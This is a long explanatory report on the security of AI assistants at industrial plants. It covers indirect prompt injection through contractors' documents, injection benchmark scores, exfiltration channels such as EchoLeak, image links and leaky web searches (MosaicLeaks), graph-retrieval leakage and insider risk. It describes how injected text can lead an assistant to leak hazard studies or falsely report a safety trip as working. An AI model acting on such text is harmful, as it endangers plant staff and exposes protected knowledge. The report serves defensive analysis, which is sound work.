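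This does weaken one kind of protection. If a site relies on its documents being scattered and tedious to read, an attacker can use software to get through them. Separate passwords and permissions should hold up better because they don't depend on tedium, though more capable attackers may get past those more often too. If the yearly chance of a breach doubled from 5% to 10% for each store, the chance of losing all three facts from independent stores would rise eightfold, to 0.1%. The chance of losing them all from a combined store would be 10%, still 100 times higher.

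An agent exploring a network can't easily learn everything in a full map. It may be able to find controllers and work out what they do, but the reasoning behind a five-minute margin, the worst case that a HAZOP team imagined and the repair history of a sensor are usually in documents. The UK National Cyber Security Centre notes that designers typically give safety controllers few network connections, so these may be harder to reach. Exploration also happens on the site's own network, where defenders have some chance of noticing it, whereas a thief can study a stolen map anywhere.

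The same progress in AI makes a stolen map more useful. An intruder without engineering training might once have struggled to understand a hazard study, but a language model can now explain much of it in plain words, as plant assistants do for their own users. A site deciding what to protect first therefore has good reason to start with its hazard studies and fault histories, and to worry somewhat less about its network diagrams, which an AI agent is more likely to reconstruct by exploring the network.

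## How untrusted text can take control of the assistant

An outsider can influence the depot's assistant without breaking into the records it searches, because plants take in documents from other companies every day. Suppose the contractor who repairs Tank 1's sensor emails a service report, to which an intruder on the contractor's computer has added a hidden line meant for language models. Someone files the report where the assistant can find it. When an operator next asks about Tank 1, retrieval copies the report into the context next to bypass record 14, and the model may act on the hidden line as if the depot had written it.

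This is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. Security specialists call the depot's case indirect because the attacker never uses the assistant and only writes text that the assistant later processes. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant, which would normally require a login at a plant.

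### One sequence of tokens

Databases have a problem that looks similar. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written site pastes a visitor's text into the command. A visitor who knows SQL can then write part of the command, and may be able to read or change the whole database. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so the database never runs it.

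In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, warned developers not to expect a cure for language models like the one for SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts which token is likely to come next in a sequence, and that sequence includes the depot's standing instructions, the operator's question and the contractor's report.

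Developers try to add a boundary by labeling each piece of text with its source and training the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over retrieved documents. This ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, makes a model less likely to act on a stray command, but the model's architecture doesn't enforce it. The programmer Simon Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the style of a text affected models more than its label did. Text that resembled a model's private reasoning could have some of the same influence as that reasoning, even though it was in the part of the context reserved for the user.

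Plant records make the distinction even harder because many of them consist of instructions, such as to close one valve before opening another. The assistant has to relay these instructions accurately, and sometimes has to follow a procedure's advice about which record to consult, so it would be useless if it ignored every command in a document. It has to judge whether the writer meant each command for the operator or for the assistant.

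Blocking suspicious phrases does not help much either. David C notes that an attacker can reword a command in endless ways, and advises caution about any product whose makers promise to stop prompt injection completely.

### The confused deputy

The National Cyber Security Centre prefers to call a language model in this position an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a much older idea. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, and could tell it which file to put debugging notes in. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory.

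The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer told the compiler to write the debugging notes to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the notes overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to keep the two apart. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The same thing can happen at the depot. An assistant that reads only contractors' reports can do little damage if one of them contains an injection. If the depot then gives it access to the hazard studies so that it can answer questions about margins better, the old reports become dangerous even though nobody has changed them.

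Tymshare's engineers first tried letting the compiler declare which authority it was using for each request, but this soon grew complicated because some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred what he called capabilities. The customer would give the compiler a single token that both identified a file and carried the customer's permission to write to it, and the compiler could use only that token for the customer's notes. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

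A compiler can keep two tokens apart because its programmers decide which line of code uses each one. A language model mixes everything in its context before it produces a request, so nobody can reliably tell whether the request came from the operator's question or the contractor's report. David C therefore calls the model *inherently* confusable, and argues that developers can reduce the risk and impact but not remove them. The software around the model is ordinary code, though, and it can still block a request that the model should not be able to make.

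### What a plant assistant reads

Some of the outside text is obvious, such as suppliers' manuals, contractors' reports, emails and delivery notes. Maintenance tickets are less obvious because they look like internal records, but a visiting technician may have typed the fault description, or someone may have pasted it from an email. The assistant in the Ontario pilot searched vendor manuals, and a tool that draws on a nuclear station's maintenance history will probably process text written by many people.

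Keeping the assistant off the internet reduces the number of people who can send it text, but it doesn't protect against malicious text in a manual that arrives on a disc or through the purchasing department. GE Vernova's assistant is less exposed because it uses fixed code to follow links. Text hidden in a signal's description could perhaps distort the model's explanation, but it could not change which links the code follows.

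Injected text can also spread from one document to another. Willison describes Håkon Måløy's work on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could affect a new document that Copilot was helping to write, and Copilot could copy the instructions into it. The new document could then carry them into later work, even without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix before Måløy published in July 2026, but no measure yet covered the whole class of attack.

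At a plant, that would make it unsafe to trust a document just because a colleague wrote it. If an engineer uses the assistant to draft a monthly report from the contractor's files, the depot should treat the report as partly the contractor's text and record the sources of each draft. Otherwise, staff who find and delete one bad file will not know which other documents to check.

### Disclosure and false answers

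An injection can lead the assistant to reveal part of the map by putting a trip point or a passage from a hazard study into something that reaches an outsider, such as an email or a web request. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, recounts how the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let a crafted email extract confidential data in 2025 without anyone clicking on anything. Such a leak requires an assistant with access to the secret and a way for the secret to get out.

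Untrusted text can also make the assistant give a false answer about whether protections are working, which requires neither. In David C's recruitment example, a company asks a model whether a CV meets its requirements, and the candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it. The company gets the wrong answer even though nothing leaks. At the depot, the hidden line in the service report might lead the assistant to tell an operator that the high-level trip on Tank 1 is back in service. The operator would then start the two o'clock delivery with no working trip.

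That answer would not cause an overflow by itself. The operator would also have to fail to stop the delivery in time and then fail to deal with the alarm. The operator has other evidence, because the bypass indicator is lit and the outgoing shift has mentioned the repair. But an assistant becomes more dangerous as people come to trust it, since an operator who has had a hundred correct answers may stop looking at the indicator.

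A false answer can also err towards caution. If the assistant wrongly told operators that trips were out of service, the depot would lose deliveries, and staff might discount the assistant's later warnings, even true ones.

Disclosure and false answers need different defences. Removing the hazard studies from the assistant limits what it can disclose, but an operator who asks whether the trip is working could still get a false answer. To guard against that, the screen should show the bypass record beside the answer, or a rule-checking program should supply the state of the trip.

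Deleting the bad report would correct the assistant's next answer about the trip, but an operator might already have acted on the previous one. Deleting the report also would not undo the disclosure of a hazard study.

### What the laboratories count

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an internal model it trained to attack other models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the training as self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it made a defending model fail, for instance by getting it to act on text planted in an email or a file. The defending models earned a reward for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI spent about as much computing power on this training as on some of its largest runs of further training for its products.

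In one test, GPT-Red and human testers attacked GPT-5.1, an older model, in the same set of scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. An attacker may try each scenario many times, so these figures measure how often an attacker eventually succeeded rather than how often each attempt did.

OpenAI's scores for its newer models count single attempts instead. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the attacker controls one message, and the failure rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the model. In the direct test, a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's. In the indirect test, the testers hide the attack in material from a tool and mainly count cases where the model does something outside the user's original request.

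GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the indirect figure and warns that the percentages do not measure the chance of a breach in real use.

In October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, covering the models it had just brought to ChatGPT. 鲍 reports the document's scores in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, and OpenAI again used GPT-Red. The smaller GPT-6 Luna, which free users get, scored 99.79% and 95.80%. If OpenAI counted attempts as it had in July, 2.87% of the indirect attacks on Sol succeeded.

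The indirect score matters more when the concern is outsiders, who can send documents but can't normally log in. It is a weaker guide to false answers. An assistant that wrongly says a trip works is still describing the trip, as the operator asked, so a test for actions outside the request might miss the error.

Anthropic's figures come from other tests. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 reports a success rate of 0.41% for attackers who adapted their methods to a coding agent, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next release, notes a further improvement against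 indirect injection. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and their system card again has a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The scores of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol don't show which model is more robust, because the attackers, tasks and number of tries all differ. It also matters what the 0.41% measures. If it is the success rate for single attempts, and attempts were independent, an attacker who used all 200 in one scenario would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is far more robust than GPT-6 Sol's score suggests GPT-6 Sol is.

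### Fifty attempts

Suppose each attack on an assistant has a 2.87% chance of succeeding, independent of the others. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 23% chance (0.9713^50) of failing every time, and so about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of at least one success first exceeds 50% at the 24th attempt.

The same sum for each of the models with a published indirect score gives:

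| Model | Indirect attempts that succeeded | Chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 88% |

Sol improved between the two generations and Luna apparently got worse, although OpenAI may have changed the test. Moderately lowering the failure rate per attempt does little to stop a persistent attacker. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts below 1%, the assistant could fail on no more than about one attempt in 5,000, or 0.02%. GPT-6 Sol meets that standard in the direct test, but its failure rate in the indirect test is more than 100 times that limit.

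Real attempts are not independent, though, so 77% is not a forecast for any plant. An average of 2.87% could come from very different patterns of failure. If 2.87% of assistants failed every time because of how their owners set them up, and the rest never failed, 50 attempts on the depot's assistant would have the same 2.87% chance of success as one. If instead one assistant in ten failed on 28.7% of attempts and the others never did, the average would still be 2.87%, but the chance of success over 50 attempts would be about 10%. Repeating an attack that has already failed is therefore less likely to work than the simple multiplication implies.

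Attackers do better when they learn from their failures. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, refined its attack, and then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including cancelling another customer's order. The machine's owner would not have seen the failures in the simulation, whereas failures on a live system warn its defenders. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their methods, and recommends logging enough to notice failed tool requests, which may be the early stages of an attack.

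An average success rate can also hide one method that works much better than the rest, and an attacker would choose the best method available. An early version of GPT-Red found a family of direct attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts that family's success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol at below 10%. This is a large improvement, but the 10% upper bound is still far above the 0.05% average across all of GPT-Red's direct attacks.

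An assistant can block every attack in a test and still be vulnerable. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where an automatic check approves or blocks the agent's actions. Willison reports that none of 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded. Even if those attempts were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.4%, which would give an attacker roughly an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Attempts within one scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Later that month, a researcher reported a targeted attack that worked in most runs against the same product, although Willison accepts that it was not prompt injection in the usual sense.

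### Whether training will be enough

One argument for relying on training is that test scores have improved quickly. In one of OpenAI's tests of known attacks delivered through search results and other tools, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91%. On OpenAI's hardest direct test, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that Sol improved without losing general abilities or refusing harmless requests more often. The company expects stronger attacking models to keep producing stronger defenders.

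Results outside the laboratories are similar. Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed.

Supporters can also point out that a plant has to compare the assistant with the people who would otherwise do the checking. In a controlled study that Anthropic cited, 1,053 paid developers approved or refused a coding agent's actions, and the researchers swapped in a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those commands. The study undermines any plan that relies on an operator to approve every action the assistant takes. But the automatic check would still have let 11% of the commands through, and a plant has options besides a tired person and a trained model.

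David C considers what happens when training fails. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who confuses the model can use every tool the model can call. If a system's owner can't accept the consequences, a language model may be the wrong choice. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which programmers knew about in the 1990s. Few websites had dealt with it when attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to change how people built them. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course but never be completely fixed.

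The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark of office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and in *FrontierBreach* it reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested. PromptArmor sells defences, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but a working attack is hard to dismiss on those grounds.

In practice, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red alongside human testers, monitoring and layered safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which puts fixed limits on features that an attacker could use to extract data. OpenAI would have had less reason to build this mode if it expected training to solve the problem soon. David C recommends techniques that make injection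 harder, as long as nobody mistakes them for a guarantee.

The failure rate a site could accept is still disputed, and it depends on how much damage one successful injection could do. A programmer whose agent damages a file can often restore it from a copy. Willison thinks the laboratories' training works, but he still advises against any system in which one injection could cause irreversible damage. That advice covers giving an assistant a full map. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent in the company's web browser becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more useful. An assistant that can explain a whole plant's protection would attract more determined attackers than the average test scenario represents.

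The depot could reasonably let a well-trained model summarise supplier manuals, even though it will occasionally go wrong. It could also let the model answer questions about bypass 14 if operators can see the record and the indicator themselves. For the hazard studies, even GPT-6 Sol's indirect score is too low to rely on the model's resistance alone. The depot should set up the assistant so that a successful injection in a contractor's report cannot reach those studies.

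## How the knowledge can leave through the assistant

The hidden line in the contractor's service report might get the depot's assistant to fetch the hazard study for Tank 1, but the intruder who wrote the line gains nothing until the study reaches somewhere they can read it. Security specialists call this step exfiltration, the movement of protected information to someone not entitled to it. An assistant could send the study out through several channels, and some of them can carry information off the site even without an attack.

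### Channels out of the context

The knowledge can leave most obviously through the assistant's answers, because the assistant's job is to put parts of the map into words. Whoever reads an answer can copy it into an email or print it. If an engineer asks the assistant to draft a note to the contractor about Tuesday's repair, the draft may include the trip point because it was in the context and looked relevant. Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it, so this check depends on how carefully the user reads the draft.

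Requests to outside services are a second way the knowledge can leave. An assistant that searches the web sends its search terms to the search company, and one that orders parts sends the supplier a description of what has failed. If the depot rents a model that runs on a provider's computers, each question sends the provider the whole context, including any retrieved records. CISA and its partners advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by an outside party.

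A leak can also start on the provider's computers. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in which the data left directly from OpenAI's cloud, where the customer's own defences could not detect it. A depot that monitored only its own network would also miss such a leak.

Links and images can also carry data. To display a picture stored on another server, a chat window has to send a request, which can include text. Microsoft (2025) lists this among the techniques researchers have demonstrated. The user's browser fetches the picture automatically, whereas an ordinary link carries data only if somebody clicks it. Microsoft's list also includes covert signals, where an outsider learns one yes-or-no fact from whether the assistant used a certain tool.

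Even a single yes-or-no fact can be sensitive, such as whether Tank 1's high-level trip is working. A limit on how much data may leave the site would protect a long hazard study fairly well but do almost nothing to protect bypass record 14, which contains that fact.

Saved conversations leak more slowly. CISA and its partners want operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, and the log gradually collects excerpts from every document users ask about. Microsoft lists a user's conversation history among the things an attacker may look for through an injection. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and list users' own questions among the data that can leak later. At the depot, the log might leave the site in a backup or in a batch of wrong answers that someone sends to the software supplier.

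### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily use an injection to trick a system into sending out private data if the system has access to that data, takes in text the attacker could have written, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data.

The depot's assistant meets the conditions if it can search the hazard studies, read contractors' reports and send email. Somebody probably added each ability for a sensible reason, perhaps in different years. Without email or any other way to send data out, the hidden line could still distort an answer, but the assistant couldn't leak the study. Without access to the hazard studies, it could send out only less sensitive records. Outsiders' text is harder to remove because maintenance records are full of it.

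A single tool can meet more than one of the conditions, so counting tools is not a reliable way to check. An email tool meets two, since it brings in strangers' text and sends messages. Willison describes a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub that met all three because it could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish.

The conditions are a rule of thumb, and the one about private data is the hardest for a plant to apply because of aggregation risk. A site that removed only its hazard studies, and left the delivery schedule and bypass record 14 in place, might wrongly believe it had removed the private data.

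Willison's article lists 17 cases of this kind of attack on real products between April 2023 and June 2025. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That makes sense, because a programmer can stop a chat window from loading pictures from unknown servers even if the model still follows injected text.

### EchoLeak

The best-known of these cases is EchoLeak, the email flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its public record at GCVE (2025) shows that an attacker did not need a login. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Analysts at the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, mainly because they judged that the damage would stay within the affected system and that the attacker could not alter anything. Both ratings put the loss of confidentiality at the highest level.

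*Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before the public heard of it in June 2025 and knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited it. CISA's entry in the record, dated 14 June, also lists exploitation as "none". EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such a leak was possible in a widely used product, but not that one happened.

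Training staff not to click on suspicious links would not have helped, because the attack didn't require a click. A plant needs a defence that works even when staff do nothing wrong and an attacker has already fooled the model. In an account of its own approach, published the month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft also assumes that some injections will get through. It tries to prevent and detect them, but also designs its products so that those it misses will not harm the customer. Where it can, it uses what it calls deterministic defences, which are fixed rules in ordinary code that guarantee a particular attack will fail. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that technique and then looked for variants, such as certain untrusted links.

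But a fixed rule covers only the channels its designers thought of. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described another Microsoft assistant whose messages could contain outside images. Opening a message could leak data, including links that let an attacker download the user's files. He also described Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which by default connects only to a short list of approved sites. The security company PromptArmor found a way to get files out through one of them, which belonged to Anthropic.

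### Searches that reveal what they draw on

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies a leak that, unlike the cases so far, needs no planted text and no attacker inside the system. The paper tests AI agents that answer questions from a company's private documents and the public web. Information could leak to an observer who read the web searches the agents made as part of their work.

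The benchmark has 1,001 tasks. Each is a chain of two to seven short questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Of these chains, 790 use both private documents and the web, 207 use only private documents, and four use only the web. The private documents are synthetic records of three invented companies, and the web pages come from a fixed collection.

In the paper's example, an agent looks for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer called Lee's Market. Two of its web searches name the company and the growth figure it wants. It then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document, and its next search asks about something else that involves 15%. Each search looks innocent by itself, but an observer who reads them in order can guess that Lee's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020.

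The observer is a language model that sees the web searches of one task, in order. It does not see the private documents, the agent's reasoning or the final answer. A search company would be in this position, and so would anyone who could read its logs. Gurung and colleagues measure leakage at three levels:

- Intent leakage means that the observer can work out what the agent is researching.
- Answer leakage means that the observer, when given a question about the private documents, can answer it.
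- Full-information leakage means that the observer can state a true private fact without being given any question.

The headline rate is the share of runs in which the observer got at least one private answer or fact wholly or partly right. It does not include intent leakage.

Six openly available models leaked in 9.7% to 42.9% of runs. The model that leaked least, Gemma4-31B-IT, also answered the most chains correctly, so good answers do not require leaky searches. Instructions to avoid leaking cut Gemma's rate from 9.7% to 1.9% but left another model's at about 40%.

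The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways and tested it on documents from a company that was not in its training data.

| Version of the small model | Chains answered fully correctly | Runs that leaked | Web searches per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Before training, with instructions not to leak | 44.5% | 25.5% | 3.2 |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
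| Trained for accuracy and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for accuracy alone made the leak worse, partly because the model searched more. A supplier who trains a plant's assistant by rewarding correct answers could therefore make it leak more without meaning to, and an accuracy test would show only that its answers had improved.

The privacy training works by penalising searches that give something away. A second, trained model estimates the probability P that a set of searches leaks private information. Each time the agent sends a new batch of searches, the software works out two penalties and applies the larger:

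- direct penalty = P(new batch) − 0.5
- mosaic penalty = P(all recent searches) − P(recent searches without the new batch), where the subtracted value counts as at least 0.5

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the new batch alone scores 0.3, the earlier searches score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.9. The direct penalty is zero, since 0.3 is below 0.5. The mosaic penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The agent therefore learns to avoid a search that is harmless alone but reveals too much when combined with earlier ones. The model leaked in 15.1% of runs when the researchers trained it with only the direct penalty, and in 6.5% when they used both.

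The privacy-trained model leaked less even though it made more searches than before training. It named the company in 16.8% of its searches instead of 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3% instead of 17.3%. A simple filter that removed the company's name and other names the agent had seen in private documents had a similar effect, cutting the untrained model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% with no loss of accuracy. Removing every name the filter could recognise from the privacy-trained model's searches cut leakage to 1.1%, but the share of chains the model answered correctly fell to 52.6%.

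The measured improvement depends partly on the observer. On 100 of the test chains, the original observer found leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs. When Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was the observer and judge, it found them in 14.3%, down from 52.0% before training. The training hid the research subject much less well than it hid private facts, and Opus 4.7 could still identify the subject in about three-quarters of runs.

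The subject of a search can be enough to reveal a plant's weakness. If the depot's assistant searches for known faults in a certain level sensor, and then for guidance on petrol tanks whose overfill trip is out of service, the search company can guess what is wrong at the depot without seeing any figures. The assistant needs only private knowledge and a way to send information out to reveal this much. Willison's other condition isn't necessary, so a depot that kept every contractor's report away from the assistant would still be exposed.

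These rates do not predict how often agents would leak at a real site, because the researchers built the tasks to tempt agents into leaking and discarded questions where a web search would not need the private answer. They describe showing an observer all of one task's searches as a stress test, and an observer who saw only some would probably learn less. But a search company may see a site's searches for years, and the study did not test what an observer could learn across many tasks. Even at a 6.5% rate, 100 tasks as tempting as these would produce about six or seven leaks.

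### Entities and relations

Many plant assistants would keep their records in a knowledge graph, which affects what a person can extract by asking questions. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published with the ACL conference on computational linguistics, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2026) conclude that graph-based retrieval may leak less of the original text than plain retrieval but leaks far more entities and relations (the graph's nodes and links).

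In the 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers built graphs from 5,000 emails from employees of the energy company Enron and 5,000 conversations between doctors and patients. They sent each system 250 questions designed to extract private information. The attacker could only ask questions and read the answers. For each question, the researchers measured how many of the entities and relations the software retrieved appeared in the answer.

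For questions aimed at particular information, plain retrieval leaked between 3% and 14% of relations, depending on the model and the documents. Microsoft's GraphRAG leaked between 34% and 74%, and another graph system, LightRAG, between 28% and 60%. In one test on the medical graph, the share of entities exposed rose from about 5% after 50 questions to more than 27% after 250.

The evidence that graphs leak less original text is much weaker. In the preprint's figures, every system copied few passages from the source documents, and plain retrieval copied almost none. The researchers also tested plain retrieval with questions they had tailored to graphs, which may make plain retrieval look safer than it is. A site should not choose a graph in the hope of keeping its documents' wording private.

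Most of the text that the graph systems repeated came from descriptions a language model wrote while building the graph. A plant that secures its original documents could therefore still leak their content through these descriptions, unless it protects both equally well.

The simple defences that Liu and colleagues tried gave little protection. Telling the model not to reveal sensitive data barely reduced leaks. Retrieving only records that closely matched the question helped, but at the strictest setting the software retrieved almost nothing for most questions. Summarising records before the model saw them reduced leaks from random questions but sometimes increased leaks from targeted ones.

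These experiments used emails and medical conversations, and MosaicLeaks used business documents, so neither study tested safety records. The results should still concern anyone who puts control logic in a graph, because most of what is secret in control logic is how the parts are connected. Anyone can guess that a petrol tank has a level sensor and an inlet valve. The useful knowledge is which sensor closes which valve, through what logic, and which bypass breaks the connection. *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (2026) argues more generally that a graph's value lies in its connections rather than in isolated facts.

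GE Vernova's assistant displays the nodes and links it retrieves, so by Liu and colleagues' measure it would leak all of them every time. This is the right behaviour when the operator is entitled to see them, and hiding the links would make mistakes harder to catch. A lower leakage score is therefore not always better at a plant. The score matters when the person asking should not see the links, or when the answer reaches people other than the one who asked. Permissions determine how much of the graph each user can reach.

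### What an isolated network leaves open

GE Vernova's assistant and Diablo Canyon's search tool both run without the cloud. An assistant on a network with no outside connection cannot search the web, load a picture from an outside server or email a stranger. An injected instruction can still reach it in a supplier's manual, but the assistant has no immediate way to send anything back to the attacker. Isolation would have stopped both EchoLeak and the searches in MosaicLeaks.

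| Channel | What has to happen for information to leave | On a fully isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Someone passes it on, by mistake or on purpose | Open |
| Requests to outside services | The assistant uses a web search, a hosted model or another outside tool | Closed |
| Automatically loaded images | The chat window displays the answer | Closed |
| Links | Someone clicks | Closed, unless someone copies the link to a connected computer |
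| Saved conversations | Someone copies, exports or steals the log | Open through backups, exports and support work |

A site has to check that the assistant is on the isolated network. CISA and its partners say that language models typically run on a company's business networks, potentially using data exported from the plant. They recommend one-way transfers for these exports so that the AI system cannot become a permanent route into the plant. This protects the controllers well, but it leaves a copy of the map on a network with email and web access, where it could leave through any channel in the table.

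Truly isolated plants are also becoming less common. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with partner agencies, describes plant systems as more interconnected than ever. It recommends that every connection start from inside the plant, so that the plant's network does not have to accept connections from outside. This makes it harder for an intruder to get in but does much less to stop information getting out, because a connection that starts inside can carry data outwards. The site therefore also has to control what each connection may carry. The guidance warns that the edge of a plant's network can be hard to find. An unsecured radio link, for example, may connect the plant to the outside without appearing on the network diagrams.

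A drawback of isolation is that the assistant can't look up a manufacturer's latest warning about a faulty sensor. The depot could download such warnings for everyone on a regular schedule, rather than in response to a particular fault. If it doesn't, an engineer will probably search for the warning from an office computer, and the search company will learn much the same thing as it would have from the assistant's search. MosaicLeaks measured searches by AI agents, but an observer could draw the same inferences from the same words typed by a person.

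Even when the network is perfectly isolated, people who read the assistant's answers can take them outside. An operator can photograph the screen, an engineer can take a printed trace home, and a technician can copy the conversation log onto a drive. Isolating the network also does not establish whether the person at the keyboard needs the information for work.

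## Misuse by authorised people and by the assistant itself

In early 2000, sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, a coastal district of Queensland, Australia, kept malfunctioning. The control system was new, so engineers first looked for ordinary faults. But Vitek Boden was causing the malfunctions. He had worked for the company that installed the system, and the local council had since turned him down for a job. In their 2008 case study of the attack, Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss count at least 46 occasions on which he sent commands to the equipment. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

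An insider is a person or system that can misuse its legitimate access. Boden no longer had any right to use the equipment, and Abrams and Weiss point out that he had never been an employee of the council he attacked. But he still knew how the system worked. Cancelling a contractor's login when a job ends doesn't remove what the contractor has learned.

### What an assistant changes

Boden got his knowledge by working on the system. An assistant with a full map could give a newcomer much of that knowledge quickly and in ordinary language. A delivery scheduler at the depot, who has never read a logic diagram and only needs to know about delays, could ask why the two o'clock delivery has to wait and learn which sensor bypass 14 disables.

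Staff with an assistant may also need an expert's help less often, and the small Ontario pilot offers slight evidence of this. That would probably help dishonest staff too, because an expert who gets an odd question may ask why the person wants to know.

An assistant can also give staff information from outside their own jobs. If the depot kept paper records, the hazard studies might be in the safety engineer's office and the delivery contracts in the commercial office, and people would notice if someone from one office kept reading the other's files. An assistant connected to both sets of files gives everyone the same answers unless permission checks prevent it.

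However, an assistant can make it harder for an insider to study a safety system unnoticed, because the software around it can log every question, who asked it and which records the assistant fetched. A paper drawing keeps no trace of who has studied it. Whether the assistant raises or lowers insider risk overall depends a good deal on whether anyone reads the log.

### One account, three explanations

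Suppose the log shows a late-night request from an engineer's account for the trip points, current bypasses and safety margins of every tank at the depot. The log entries would look the same whether the engineer was collecting material for an attack, was careless and preparing a training talk that would go out by ordinary email, or was asleep while someone else used a stolen password.

However, careless users, impersonators and malicious engineers call for different defences. An on-screen notice that hazard studies must stay on site would stop many careless users but no malicious ones. Requiring a physical security key as well as a password would stop most impersonators, but not an engineer who has the key. The depot can't screen out a malicious engineer at login, so it has to limit what one account can reach and make misuse likely to be discovered.

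Phoning the engineer is a sensible first response because it quickly reveals an impersonator. The caller should ask rather than accuse, since most people whose logs look strange will have an ordinary reason.

### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should think of the model itself in much the same way. He reasons that engineers could trace what a traditional program did to a particular piece of its code, but nobody can yet do this for a leading AI model. Companies are nevertheless giving such models access to their most sensitive data and letting them take important actions.

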